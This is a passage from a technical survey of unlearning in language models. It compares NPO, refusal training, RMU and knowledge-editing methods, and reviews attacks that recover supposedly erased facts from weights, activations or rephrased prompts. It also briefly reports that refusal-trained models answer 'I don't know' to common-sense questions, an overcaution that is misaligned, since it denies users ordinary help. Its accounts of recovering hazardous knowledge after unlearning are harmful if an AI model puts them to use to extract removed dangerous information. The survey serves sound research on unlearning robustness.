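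$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where π_ref is the probability under the original model and β is a positive constant. As the answer's probability approaches zero, the loss approaches (2/β) log 1, which is zero, so it has a floor. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[W\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

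Without the factor W, this would be the gradient of plain ascent. At the start the two probabilities are equal and W is 1, so the first step is the same. Now suppose that β is 0.1 and the answer has become 10¹⁰ times less likely than it was. (This is less extreme than it sounds. It happens to a ten-token answer if the probability of each token falls to a tenth.) The ratio of the probabilities is 10⁻¹⁰, and raising it to the power 0.1 gives 0.1. Dividing the top and bottom of W by π_ref^β then gives

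$$W=\frac{2\times 0.1}{0.1+1}\approx 0.18$$

| Probability of the answer, relative to the original model | Weight in plain ascent | Weight in NPO (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1/100 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 0.48 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | 0.02 |

A larger β makes the weight fall sooner. With β = 1, an answer that is a hundred times less likely than it was before unlearning has a weight of about 0.02. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches plain gradient ascent.

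Zhang and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression with forget examples that overlap little, the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. Their experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat agree. On TOFU's 10% task, NPO with a retain term was the only method they tried that passed the forget-quality threshold of 0.05 and kept most of the model's utility. With tuned weights on the two terms, it passed even when the forget set was 90% of the authors. It also gave fluent wrong answers, while ascent tended to produce repeated words or gibberish.

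This was a clear advance in 2024, but the mechanism that makes NPO stable also limits it. W depends only on how likely the answer is, so once "Trieste" has become an improbable output, NPO nearly stops changing the model, regardless of what remains in the weights. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the two methods on TOFU and judged plain ascent better at removing the targeted data, because it had a larger effect on the model.

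### Training on another answer

Instead of making the right answer less likely, a developer can make another answer more likely:

$$L_{\text{other}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big]$$

where ỹ is the substitute. This is ordinary fine-tuning on altered data. The substitute may be a plausible wrong answer such as "Lyon", which gives the method the same aim as knowledge editing, though editors usually choose the weights to change more selectively. It may also be random. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, include random labels among the methods they test and explain that these should produce nearly uniform predictions, as if the model had never seen the data. That is a questionable imitation of the retrained model, which would still lean towards an Italian city.

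Refusal training uses "I don't know" as the substitute. Maini and colleagues took 100 phrasings of it and minimised

$$L_{\text{idk}}(\theta)=L(R,\theta)+L(F_{\text{idk}},\theta)$$

where F_idk contains the questions from the forget set with refusals as their answers. The word "Trieste" occurs in neither term. If Maran had been born in Gorizia, the developer would have run exactly the same training on exactly the same text. The probability of the true answer falls only because the probabilities of all answers must add up to one, and the refusal now takes most of the total. "Trieste" can easily remain the most likely of the other answers, and the truth ratio can detect this. The lesson also spreads too far: Zhang and colleagues saw models trained this way answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

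Refusal training has one advantage over gradient ascent: its loss doesn't contain the right answer, so it can't add new traces of it. A long run of gradient ascent can make "Trieste" so unlikely that the low probability itself hints that it was the answer.

Ren and colleagues sort the methods by intention. They class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge, and refusals, incorrect answers and RMU as attempts to suppress it. They also note recent findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it. This is unsurprising given the formulas, since L_NPO has no term for the developer's intention and is close to its minimum as soon as the answer is improbable enough.

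### Scrambling the activations

RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) sets its target inside the network. A language model works in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers for every token, computes a new list and passes it on, and these numbers are the model's activations. RMU picks one layer, usually an early one, and a random direction u, which stays fixed during training. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write the loss as

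$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{orig}}(x)\rVert^2$$

where h_θ(x) is the chosen layer's activations on the text x, h_orig(x) is the same for a frozen copy of the original model, and c and α are constants. The first term pulls the activations on every forget-set text towards a single meaningless point, c·u. The second keeps the activations on retain-set text where they were.

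Li and colleagues computed the loss at one layer and changed only the weights of that layer and the two before it. Their first version, then called CUT, found the direction by comparing prompts that address the model as a novice with prompts that address it as an expert. It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, and on a broad test of general knowledge only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But it also destroyed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which Li and colleagues had hoped to keep.

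Dang, Pham and colleagues explain why such models reply with nonsense. The layers after the chosen one receive almost the same input whatever the hazardous question was. The next-token scores they compute are then close to random, and the model has low confidence in any answer. This works only if the constant c is large enough. If the original activations are longer than c, the forget term doesn't converge, which makes the method weaker in the middle and later layers unless c is adjusted to the size of the activations.

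### Why a low loss does not show removal

Suppose that one of these runs has ended with a low loss and the model no longer answers "Trieste". A developer might conclude that the weights have lost the information. The argument against that conclusion has four premises:

1. The loss depends only on the model's outputs, or on its activations at one layer, for a sample of texts.
2. Many settings of the weights give an equally low loss on that sample, and some of them still carry the information.
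3. Training starts at the original weights, which carry the information, and stops soon after the loss is low.
4. Weights close to the original ones can still carry it.

Points 1 and 2 are enough to support the conclusion that a low loss is not sufficient evidence of removal. The other two points give a reason to expect that information often survives, which is a stronger claim and easier to dispute.

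A made-up model with two weights shows how all four can be true at once. The weight s stores the birthplace, positive for Trieste and negative for Gorizia, and r controls how strongly the stored value affects the answer. The log-odds of "Trieste" against "Gorizia" are z = r·s. At the start, s is 4 and r is 1, so z is 4 and the model answers "Trieste" with probability 0.98. The developer then trains the model on random answers, half "Trieste" and half "Gorizia". The loss is lowest when z is 0, where the model has no preference.

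Training can bring z to zero by bringing either weight to zero. The gradient for r is proportional to s, and the gradient for s is proportional to r, so r at first moves four times as fast as s. If the steps are small, s² − r² stays at its starting value of 15, so training ends with r at 0 and s at √15, or about 3.87. The model now answers at chance, but the stored birthplace has lost only 3% of its size, and anyone who can read s can recover it. Had training begun with s at 1 and r at 4, the same procedure would have reached the same loss by erasing s and leaving r almost intact.

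#### Testing the premises

The first premise follows from the formulas above, because none of them contains a term for what someone could learn from the weights or covers every question that would bring up Maran's birthplace.

There is good evidence for the second. Zhao and colleagues used several gradient-based methods to make small networks for handwritten digits unlearn one digit, and stopped each when its forget-set loss matched the retrained network's. The unlearned networks' outputs still differed from one another, and all differed substantially from the retrained network's. This doesn't prove that any of them kept information about the digit, but it does show that matching the retrained network's loss doesn't ensure matching its outputs.

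In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced RMU's random direction with directions that represent concepts. With a random direction, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP fell from 54.4% to 25.6%, and with a direction for positive sentiment it fell to 26.5%. A tester could hardly tell these two models apart by their WMDP scores, but the second mistook 45% of negative sentences for positive ones, compared with 17% for the first.

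The clearest evidence that a network's weights can satisfy the unlearning loss and still keep the information comes from image classifiers. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that after unlearning, the forgotten classes remained separable inside the network, while the final layer had moved away from them. This is the two-weight example on a larger scale, with the final layer in the role of r. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that small changes near a language model's output can ruin its scores while leaving its internal features intact.

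Most unlearning methods, but not all, end training close to where it started. NPO does because its steps shrink. RMU does in a literal sense, since Li and colleagues left the weights outside three layers unchanged. Retain terms strengthen the effect, because several of them penalise any departure from the original model's behaviour. A long run of gradient ascent, however, can move the model arbitrarily far from its starting point. This may well destroy the information, but it also makes the model useless.

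Closeness to the original weights is also weaker evidence that the knowledge survives than it may seem. The fine-tuning that taught the model Maran's birthplace changed the weights only slightly. A model that had skipped her biography but learned about all the other authors would also be close to the original, so a small change could in principle really remove the knowledge. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) describes a setting where gradient ascent works. In the simple networks it analyses, the trained weights are approximately a sum with one term for each training example, so ascent can subtract the term for the forgotten example. The paper also shows that leaving the network unchanged would fail its criterion for unlearning, so the result isn't trivial.

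Nobody has shown that the weights of a large language model separate this cleanly. But the theorem rules out the claim that fine-tuning on a reversed loss can never remove anything. The fourth premise is only that nearby weights *can* keep the information, which is enough for the argument.

#### Does RMU escape the argument?

One objection is that RMU changes more than the model's outputs. If the activations at some layer are the same for every hazardous question, later layers can't distinguish the questions, so the answer can't depend on what was asked. Li and colleagues had some evidence that RMU affects the model's internal activations throughout. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the activations at every layer, and these did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for adversarial prompts, which got the original 34-billion-parameter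 model to answer in fewer than 50 steps but still produced gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500, though they tried this on only two questions.

This makes RMU harder than a trained refusal to bypass with a clever question. But its loss still depends on activations for a sample of texts, and different changes to the weights can reduce it. Training might remove the hazardous facts from the weights. It might also leave the weights that store those facts unchanged, and make the changed layers respond to hazardous text in general with a large signal that drowns out everything else. A classifier that reads the resulting activations would fail in both cases.

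The second possibility seems at least partly true. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) cites an analysis that found a significant fraction of the knowledge was recoverable after RMU, and suggested that the method partly works by detecting harmful prompts and overwriting the internal signal. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues likewise describe the random vector as noise that obscures the model's access to the knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds that RMU's training signal lies largely along the directions in which the activations already vary most, where changes are easy to reverse. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not prevent someone from retraining an open model to recover the knowledge.

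So RMU moves the training target from the output to an intermediate layer. This makes a practical difference to users who can only type questions, but it doesn't change what a low loss can prove about the weights.

### What ordinary fine-tuning changes

If unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, it helps to know how deeply fine-tuning usually changes a model. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this on small models whose abilities they could control. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often certain letters occur in a string, mostly the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count only *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* occurred exactly once more than *a*. On those examples, the model could get the right answer by continuing to count *a* and adding one.

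After fine-tuning, the models appeared to have lost the ability to count *a*. But when Jain and colleagues deleted between 5 and 15 neurons (single units of the network), the old ability returned and the new one declined. Simple classifiers could also still predict the number of *a*'s from the activations in the middle of the network. They call the part that fine-tuning added a wrapper, meaning a small, localised change on top of an ability that is still there.

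In an experiment closer to unlearning, they took small language models that could write children's stories with a plot twist and fine-tuned them to write stories without one. They then trained the models on twists again and compared them with a model that had never seen a twist in its original training. After one of the fine-tuning procedures, 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same as for the comparison model. Thirty steps of training on twists raised this to 56% for the fine-tuned model, but only to 31% for the comparison model.

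Nearly all the percentages in this comparison are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from only 16 stories, and a single difference of this size could be due to chance. However, all six reported fine-tuned models were ahead of the never-trained model after 30 steps. The never-trained model also never reached the low loss that the others regained within 300 steps.

The wrappers were clearest at small learning rates and when the model could use an old ability as a shortcut to the new task. With larger learning rates, fine-tuning sometimes altered the underlying computation. Jain and colleagues also used tiny models and none of the losses designed for unlearning. Their results therefore make it plausible that NPO or RMU changes a model only shallowly, but they don't demonstrate it.

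Later work on ordinary fine-tuning has mostly supported them. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a grammatical task strengthened mechanisms the model already had. Fine-tuning on corrupted data impaired the task by changing a few specific components, and the model relearned the task from correct data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review, concludes from several such studies that current fine-tuning methods mainly make shallow edits. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that fine-tuning changes a model's confidence in its responses more than it changes the places where the model stores facts. *Representational Inertia* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) finds that the later layers of fine-tuned models can still process the original model's internal activity.

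But most of these studies concern skills, style or refusals, and facts may behave differently. The TOFU models learned about their invented authors through fine-tuning, so fine-tuning must be able to write new facts into the weights as well as change how a model uses old ones. It can presumably overwrite facts too. In the two-weight example, that would mean changing s instead of r, and a loss computed from their product doesn't favor either change.

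## Unlearning as knowledge editing

When a developer fine-tunes a model to answer "Lyon" instead of "Trieste", the gradient determines which weights change. Knowledge editing has the same aim, but the editor first picks a few weights and then calculates how to change them. Researchers developed it mainly to correct outdated or mistaken facts. An editor can also use it for unlearning by making the new answer "I don't know".

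### A layer as a store of keys and values

Each layer of a language model contains an attention module, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward module multiplies a token's activations by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a memory. Its input is a key, k, representing a subject such as Ilse Maran. Its output is a value, v = Wk, which encodes what the model has learned about her, and later layers use it to produce an answer.

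"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Causal tracing adds noise to the subject's name in a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the undisturbed activations at one place at a time and measures how much the probability of the right answer recovers. Over 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2 XL, restoring the feed-forward activations in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name.

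Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), first computes the key k\* by placing the subject's name after 50 short random texts and averaging the inputs to W. It then searches for a value v\* that would make the model give the new answer if the layer produced it. Finally it changes the matrix:

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Meng and colleagues estimated C, the sum of kkᵀ over many other keys, from Wikipedia text. The new matrix maps k\* exactly to v\* and otherwise changes the stored values as little as possible. The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is one column multiplied by one row.

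A made-up layer with two dimensions shows the calculation. Let Maran's key be (1, 0) and another author's key be (1, 1). In the values, the first number favours "Trieste" and the second "Lyon". Suppose that

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Maran's value is then (2, 0), for Trieste, and the other author's is (0, 2), for Lyon. The editor wants Maran's value to be (0, 2) as well, so the gap v\* − Wk\* is (−2, 2). With one copy of each key in C, C⁻¹k\* is (1, −1) and the denominator is 1. The result is

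$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-2\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Both keys now give (0, 2). The other author's value hasn't changed, because (1, −1) multiplied by that author's key (1, 1) is zero. But the edit would change the output for a third author with the key (0, 1) from (−2, 2) to (0, 0). Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but they also have many more subjects to distinguish.

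The old birthplace has no influence on the new matrix. If Maran's value had been any other pair of numbers, W would have been different, but Ŵ would have been the same. The old value cancels in the same way with more keys if the layer is a perfect memory in the least-squares sense, C covers exactly the keys it stores, and v\* doesn't depend on the old answer. By the mutual-information standard, such a layer has lost the birthplace completely. So overwriting can remove a fact, at least in an idealised layer, and whether it does so in a real model depends on how closely the model resembles that layer.

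Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL one at a time, using 7,500 records from CounterFact, a dataset they built. The false answer became more probable than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For related subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. They also point out that the edits work in only one direction. After an edit to Maran's birthplace, the model might still name her when asked about writers from Trieste.

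### Editing many facts

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which edits thousands together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME insists on the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new facts. This gives one formula for a whole batch:

$$\Delta=R\,K_1^{T}\,(C_0+K_1K_1^{T})^{-1}$$

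Here K₁ holds the keys of the facts to edit, R holds the gaps between their desired and current values, and C₀ is the counterpart of C for what the layer already stores. MEMIT spreads the change across several layers, applying the formula to each in turn. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, 96.7% of the new answers were correct. When Meng and colleagues applied ROME 10,000 times in succession, only 21.0% were correct.

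The relaxed requirement matters for forgetting because a MEMIT edit doesn't cancel the old value as a ROME edit does. In the two-dimensional example, MEMIT's formula gives Maran the value (1, 1), halfway between Trieste and Lyon, because her old birthplace is among the facts the formula is meant to preserve. Later layers have to make the rest of the change. Real settings weight old and new facts differently, so the value may not be exactly halfway.

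Long sequences of edits cause another problem. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT lost almost three times fewer earlier edits than ROME when applied one fact at a time, but that both did increasing damage to neighbouring facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, responded by restricting where an edit may go. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts in a matrix K₀ and compute a projection P such that

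$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

The edit then uses only directions that the preserved keys don't use or, in practice, hardly use. In the example, (1, −1) is the only direction that doesn't affect the other author, and ROME's update already lay along it. After 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, AlphaEdit had a success rate of 98.9% on CounterFact, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. Its score on related facts still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

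*WISE* (2024) avoids most of this damage by storing edits in a separate side memory. The model retrieves an edit from there when a question requires it and otherwise relies on its main memory, as Hossain and Kagal (2025) describe in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*. This is sensible for corrections, but when it is used for unlearning, the old answer stays in the main memory, and anyone who holds the weights can switch the side memory off.

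### When the new answer is "I don't know"

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treat unlearning as a special case of editing. The edited model should satisfy

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{a refusal} & \text{if } x \text{ is a question in the forget set}\\ f_{\text{original}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The target is the same as in refusal training, but an editing method makes the change. *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) formulates editing and unlearning as one optimisation problem. They differ only in the distribution of answers that the model should produce on the targeted questions, which represents a new fact for editing and is neutral for unlearning.

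The formula is convenient because it specifies exactly what the model should output, but the definition no longer refers to the retrained model. That model would still lean towards an Italian city, so neither a refusal nor a neutral distribution matches its output. The second line of the formula can also be wrong. A model trained without the biography might answer differently when asked to list writers from Trieste, even if that question isn't in the forget set.

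| | What the developer specifies | Which weights change | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | New training examples | Often all, or a small added set | Good performance on the new task |
| Knowledge editing | A question and its new answer | A few selected matrices, or a side memory | The new answer appears, also after rephrasing, and other answers stay the same |
| Unlearning | What to forget, without a new answer | Any | The model matches one retrained without the forget set |

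An editor who wants to meet the last standard has to find out what the retrained model would have said.

### The Harry Potter experiment

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to approximate retraining the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 without the Harry Potter books. For each position in the books' text, they estimated which word a model that had never seen the books would predict, and trained the model to predict that word instead. This replaced the model's original predictions, as a knowledge edit would, but they used ordinary fine-tuning and didn't look for particular weights to change.

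They estimated these replacements in two ways. One was to train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more inclined to continue any text with Harry Potter material. Words whose scores rose in this copy are probably specific to the books. If v is the list of scores for all possible next tokens, the replacement scores are

$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_{\text{baseline}}-\alpha\,\max(0,\;v_{\text{reinforced}}-v_{\text{baseline}})$$

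with α = 5. This alone did not work well. After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model already gives almost all the probability to Ron and Hermione, so the extra training hardly raises their scores.

The other method used a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions typical of the books, which GPT-4 picked out and paired with ordinary substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch" and "Jon" for "Harry". Eldan and Russinovich ran the original model on the translated text and recorded its predictions. They combined these with the first method, then fine-tuned the model to give the resulting predictions on the untranslated text. This took about one hour on a single GPU, compared with more than 184,000 GPU-hours for pretraining.

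Eldan and Russinovich's measure of familiarity, based on completions of 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. General ability declined only a little, with the score on a benchmark of harder science questions falling from 0.440 to 0.414. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model now described a British actor, writer and director. Eldan and Russinovich did find a few leaks. The model still listed Hogwarts among fictional schools, though it attributed the school to an invented series about a "Harry Hex", and it still completed a sentence about wizards' insults with "Mudblood". They published the model and invited others to look for more leaks.

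Other papers soon reported more problems with this method. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) asked the questions in Russian, and the model replied that Harry Potter is a fictional character from J.K. Rowling's novels. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that removal "is harder than reported". *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) collected answers in which the model denied that Rowling wrote the series, or that a series of that name exists. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) automated the search for prompts that reveal retained knowledge and tested this method and three others on models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters.

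The Russian answers clearly show that the model still has information about Harry Potter, but not that it failed to match a model retrained without the books. A retrained model could easily have learned who Harry Potter is from encyclopaedia articles and fan discussions. If the goal is to match that model, the Russian answer may be right, and the answer that Harry Potter is a British actor may be wrong. Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that their method might also make the model forget what it learned from such articles, and suggested further fine-tuning to restore that knowledge.

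### Editing compared with unlearning methods

If editing can serve as unlearning, it should perform about as well as methods designed for unlearning. Li and colleagues compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and a form of preference optimisation that trains the model to answer "I don't know". One test used 40 real-world facts the models had learned in pretraining, and the other used 20 questions about invented contracts the models had learned about through fine-tuning. The scores below measure word overlap between Llama-2-7B's answers and the correct answers. A good method scores low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

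| Method | Pretrained facts: forget | Pretrained facts: retain | Fine-tuned facts: forget | Fine-tuned facts: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

For pretrained facts, AlphaEdit best balances forgetting and retention. Its score on the forget set rose only from 0.08 to 0.14 when the researchers rephrased the questions. For fine-tuned facts, it ruined most of the knowledge the model should have kept, and the unlearning methods did better. ROME and MEMIT broke the model in both tests. Because many questions can share one refusal, Li and colleagues merged five questions into each edit. With 80 facts to forget, this brought ROME and MEMIT almost level with AlphaEdit.

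These results support using editing methods as baselines for controlling output. They are much weaker evidence of removal, because every score in the table depends on what the models wrote. The researchers also measured how probable the correct answer remained. On the pretrained facts, this was 0.35 for both AlphaEdit and GRACE, another editing method, even though replies after editing with GRACE were still mostly correct. The measure is hard to interpret, since it was even higher for the model that gradient ascent had broken, but it provides no evidence that AlphaEdit erased more than GRACE.

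Hossain and Kagal included a retrained model as a reference. They tested three editing methods on TOFU's 10% task with Llama-2-7B, each with three kinds of new answer: the word "dummy", a plausible wrong answer, and an evasive reply that mentions the topic. Only two of the nine combinations passed the forget-quality threshold of 0.05, and none of the four unlearning baselines did. ROME with "dummy" passed at 0.121, but the model's utility was 0.153, compared with 0.614 for the reference. WISE preserved utility but scored far below the threshold, partly because the version they used did not apply its edits when the model generated an answer.

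The other success came from using a method called IKE with wrong answers. It had the best result in the comparison, with a forget quality of 0.249 and a utility of 0.473. IKE adds examples of the desired answers to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so the model kept every fact.

Luo and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 13 models of 1 to 123 billion parameters and up to 10,000 training samples per change. Their questions covered facts at different levels of a hierarchy, from broad concepts to single instances, and the consequences of each change. They used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning. Editing tended to spread too far, while unlearning tended not to spread far enough. In open-ended answers, the rate of unwanted changes to related facts was 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning, and the rate of incomplete forgetting was 20% for editing and 35% for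 unlearning.

Luo and colleagues used both methods to train the model towards a new fact, because they think developers more often want to update knowledge than erase it. They may be right, but their study therefore compares two ways of overwriting knowledge. It doesn't show how editing compares with an attempt to match a retrained model.

### Does the edit reach the stored fact?

The idealised layer loses the old birthplace because the edit is made where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues took ROME's success in the middle layers as evidence that facts are stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this claim on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at nine layers, and checked whether edits worked better where tracing had located the fact.

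Tracing results did not predict editing success. At ROME's default layer, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last. Tracing was hardly more useful for erasing a fact than for replacing one.

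Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. The model adds up the contributions of its layers, so a strong enough signal for "Lyon" can outweigh the others whichever layer it comes from. This is only a hypothesis, and it may instead be that causal tracing is a poor guide to where a model stores facts. In either case, a successful edit doesn't prove that the editor found where the old fact is stored, and an edit made elsewhere leaves that fact in place.

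Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, looked for the old answers directly. They took facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME or MEMIT to change each answer to "dummy", which worked better than "I don't know". An attacker with access to the weights then read the activations after intermediate layers, converted them into next-token probabilities as if they came from the last layer, and collected the most likely tokens. The attack counted as a success if the deleted answer was among 20 candidates. (Someone looking for a password or an address could try all 20.)

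The attacks on intermediate layers recovered up to 38% of the answers deleted with ROME. An attacker without access to the weights, who could only rephrase the question and collect replies, recovered 29% of them. Patil and colleagues also tried replacing the answer with a false one, as in changing "Trieste" to "Lyon". The table shows the success rate of one attack on the intermediate layers for CounterFact and for zsRE, a set of questions based on Wikipedia.

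| Edit to GPT-J | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, new answer "dummy" | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| ROME, false answer | 99.2% | 20.7% |
| MEMIT, new answer "dummy" | 67.1% | 88.6% |
| MEMIT, false answer | 98.6% | 89.7% |

On CounterFact, a false answer hid the true one from the output, but the true answer was still readable inside the model almost every time. MEMIT's edits were mostly easier to undo than ROME's. This fits the calculation above, in which MEMIT keeps part of the old value, but Patil and colleagues note that MEMIT may just have applied weaker edits.

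Some of these recoveries must be luck. Even when a model knows nothing about a university, 20 candidates for the country it is in will sometimes include the right one. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 18% that the best attack recovered from ROME's edits with a single candidate. Patil and colleagues cut the attack's success against ROME on CounterFact to 1.7% by training the intermediate layers to make nearly uniform predictions. Rephrasing the question still worked 28% of the time, so this defence had not removed the facts.

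### How long edits last

An edit that hides an old fact is useful only while it stays in place, and developers often fine-tune a model again for other purposes. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that models retained edited facts less well than facts learned in training. Facts inserted by ROME or MEMIT survived worst, depending on the task. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) tested GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 and found that full fine-tuning destroyed a much larger share of edits than methods that train only a small set of added weights. The share destroyed also grew with the number of edits.

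AlphaEdit's edits were especially fragile. This may be because AlphaEdit protects other facts by writing edits into directions that those facts don't use, so later training can change these directions without making the model worse at anything else. Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken edits, however. In one case, the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-2 XL rose by 3.4 percentage points after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

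These figures measure how many new answers survive. When a new answer disappears, the model may return to the old one or produce something else. Either outcome means that a correction has failed, but unlearning fails only if the old answer returns. A falling success rate doesn't show how often that happens.

A person who has the original model can detect and reverse a ROME edit by subtracting the original weight matrix from the edited one. The difference has rank one, which ordinary training would hardly ever produce, and its row points to the key of the edited subject. This matters little for secrecy, since anyone with the original model already has the fact. An attacker without the original has to rely on what the edit left elsewhere in the model.

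### Can overwriting amount to removal?

ROME's formula shows that overwriting can remove a fact from a layer, but Patil and colleagues' attacks show that this is not enough to remove it from a whole model. A more thorough approach would overwrite the fact everywhere the model could have learned it. Roger, Deeb's co-author, proposes something like this in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*. A developer would rewrite many documents on a dangerous subject to contain false information, then fine-tune the model on them. If the false statements are as convincing as the true ones, the model can't distinguish between them. Roger considers such a model almost as bad for an attacker as one with no information about the subject.

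Deeb and Roger had tried the simplest version, training on every wrong option of multiple-choice questions. It failed because the model recovered many of the facts after they retrained it on some of the others. Roger still thinks a more careful version could work, but sees several difficulties. Users might believe the invented information. People could also compile lists of the planted falsehoods, or collect many answers from the model and check them against another source.

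The false answers also must not follow a pattern. In a discussion below the essay, Roger considers a model edited to replace every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite. An attacker who noticed the pattern could swap the answers back. If a question has two equally likely answers and the model reliably gives the wrong one, its weights still contain the full bit of information about the right one.

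Even unsystematic falsehoods may leave much of the original information in the weights. Suppose that a model without Maran's biography would consider 50 cities equally likely as her birthplace, an uncertainty of log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. A developer teaches the model four false birthplaces so well that nobody can tell them from the true one, Trieste. The uncertainty is now log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, so the weights still carry 3.3 bits about where she was born. An attacker with 20 guesses, as in Patil and colleagues' test, would need at most five. To remove all the information, the developer would have to know which 50 cities the model would consider and make them equally convincing.

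## What remains in an unlearned model: evidence from questions, rounding and internal activity

A developer who has overwritten a fact, or trained a model to avoid it, still has to find out whether any of it remains in the model. They can test for this without further training by asking the question differently, storing the weights at lower precision, or reading the model's activations.

The same logic applies to all of them. Let Y again be the forgotten answer, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and T whatever the tester does with those weights, such as asking 50 questions and collecting the replies. If T brings in no information about Y of its own, then

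$$I(T(U(\theta));\,Y)\;\le\;I(U(\theta);\,Y)$$

By the data-processing inequality, processing the weights cannot give more information about the answer than the weights contain. So if the replies contain more information about Ilse Maran's birthplace than a good guesser would have, the weights still carry some of that information. A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a different test might find it.

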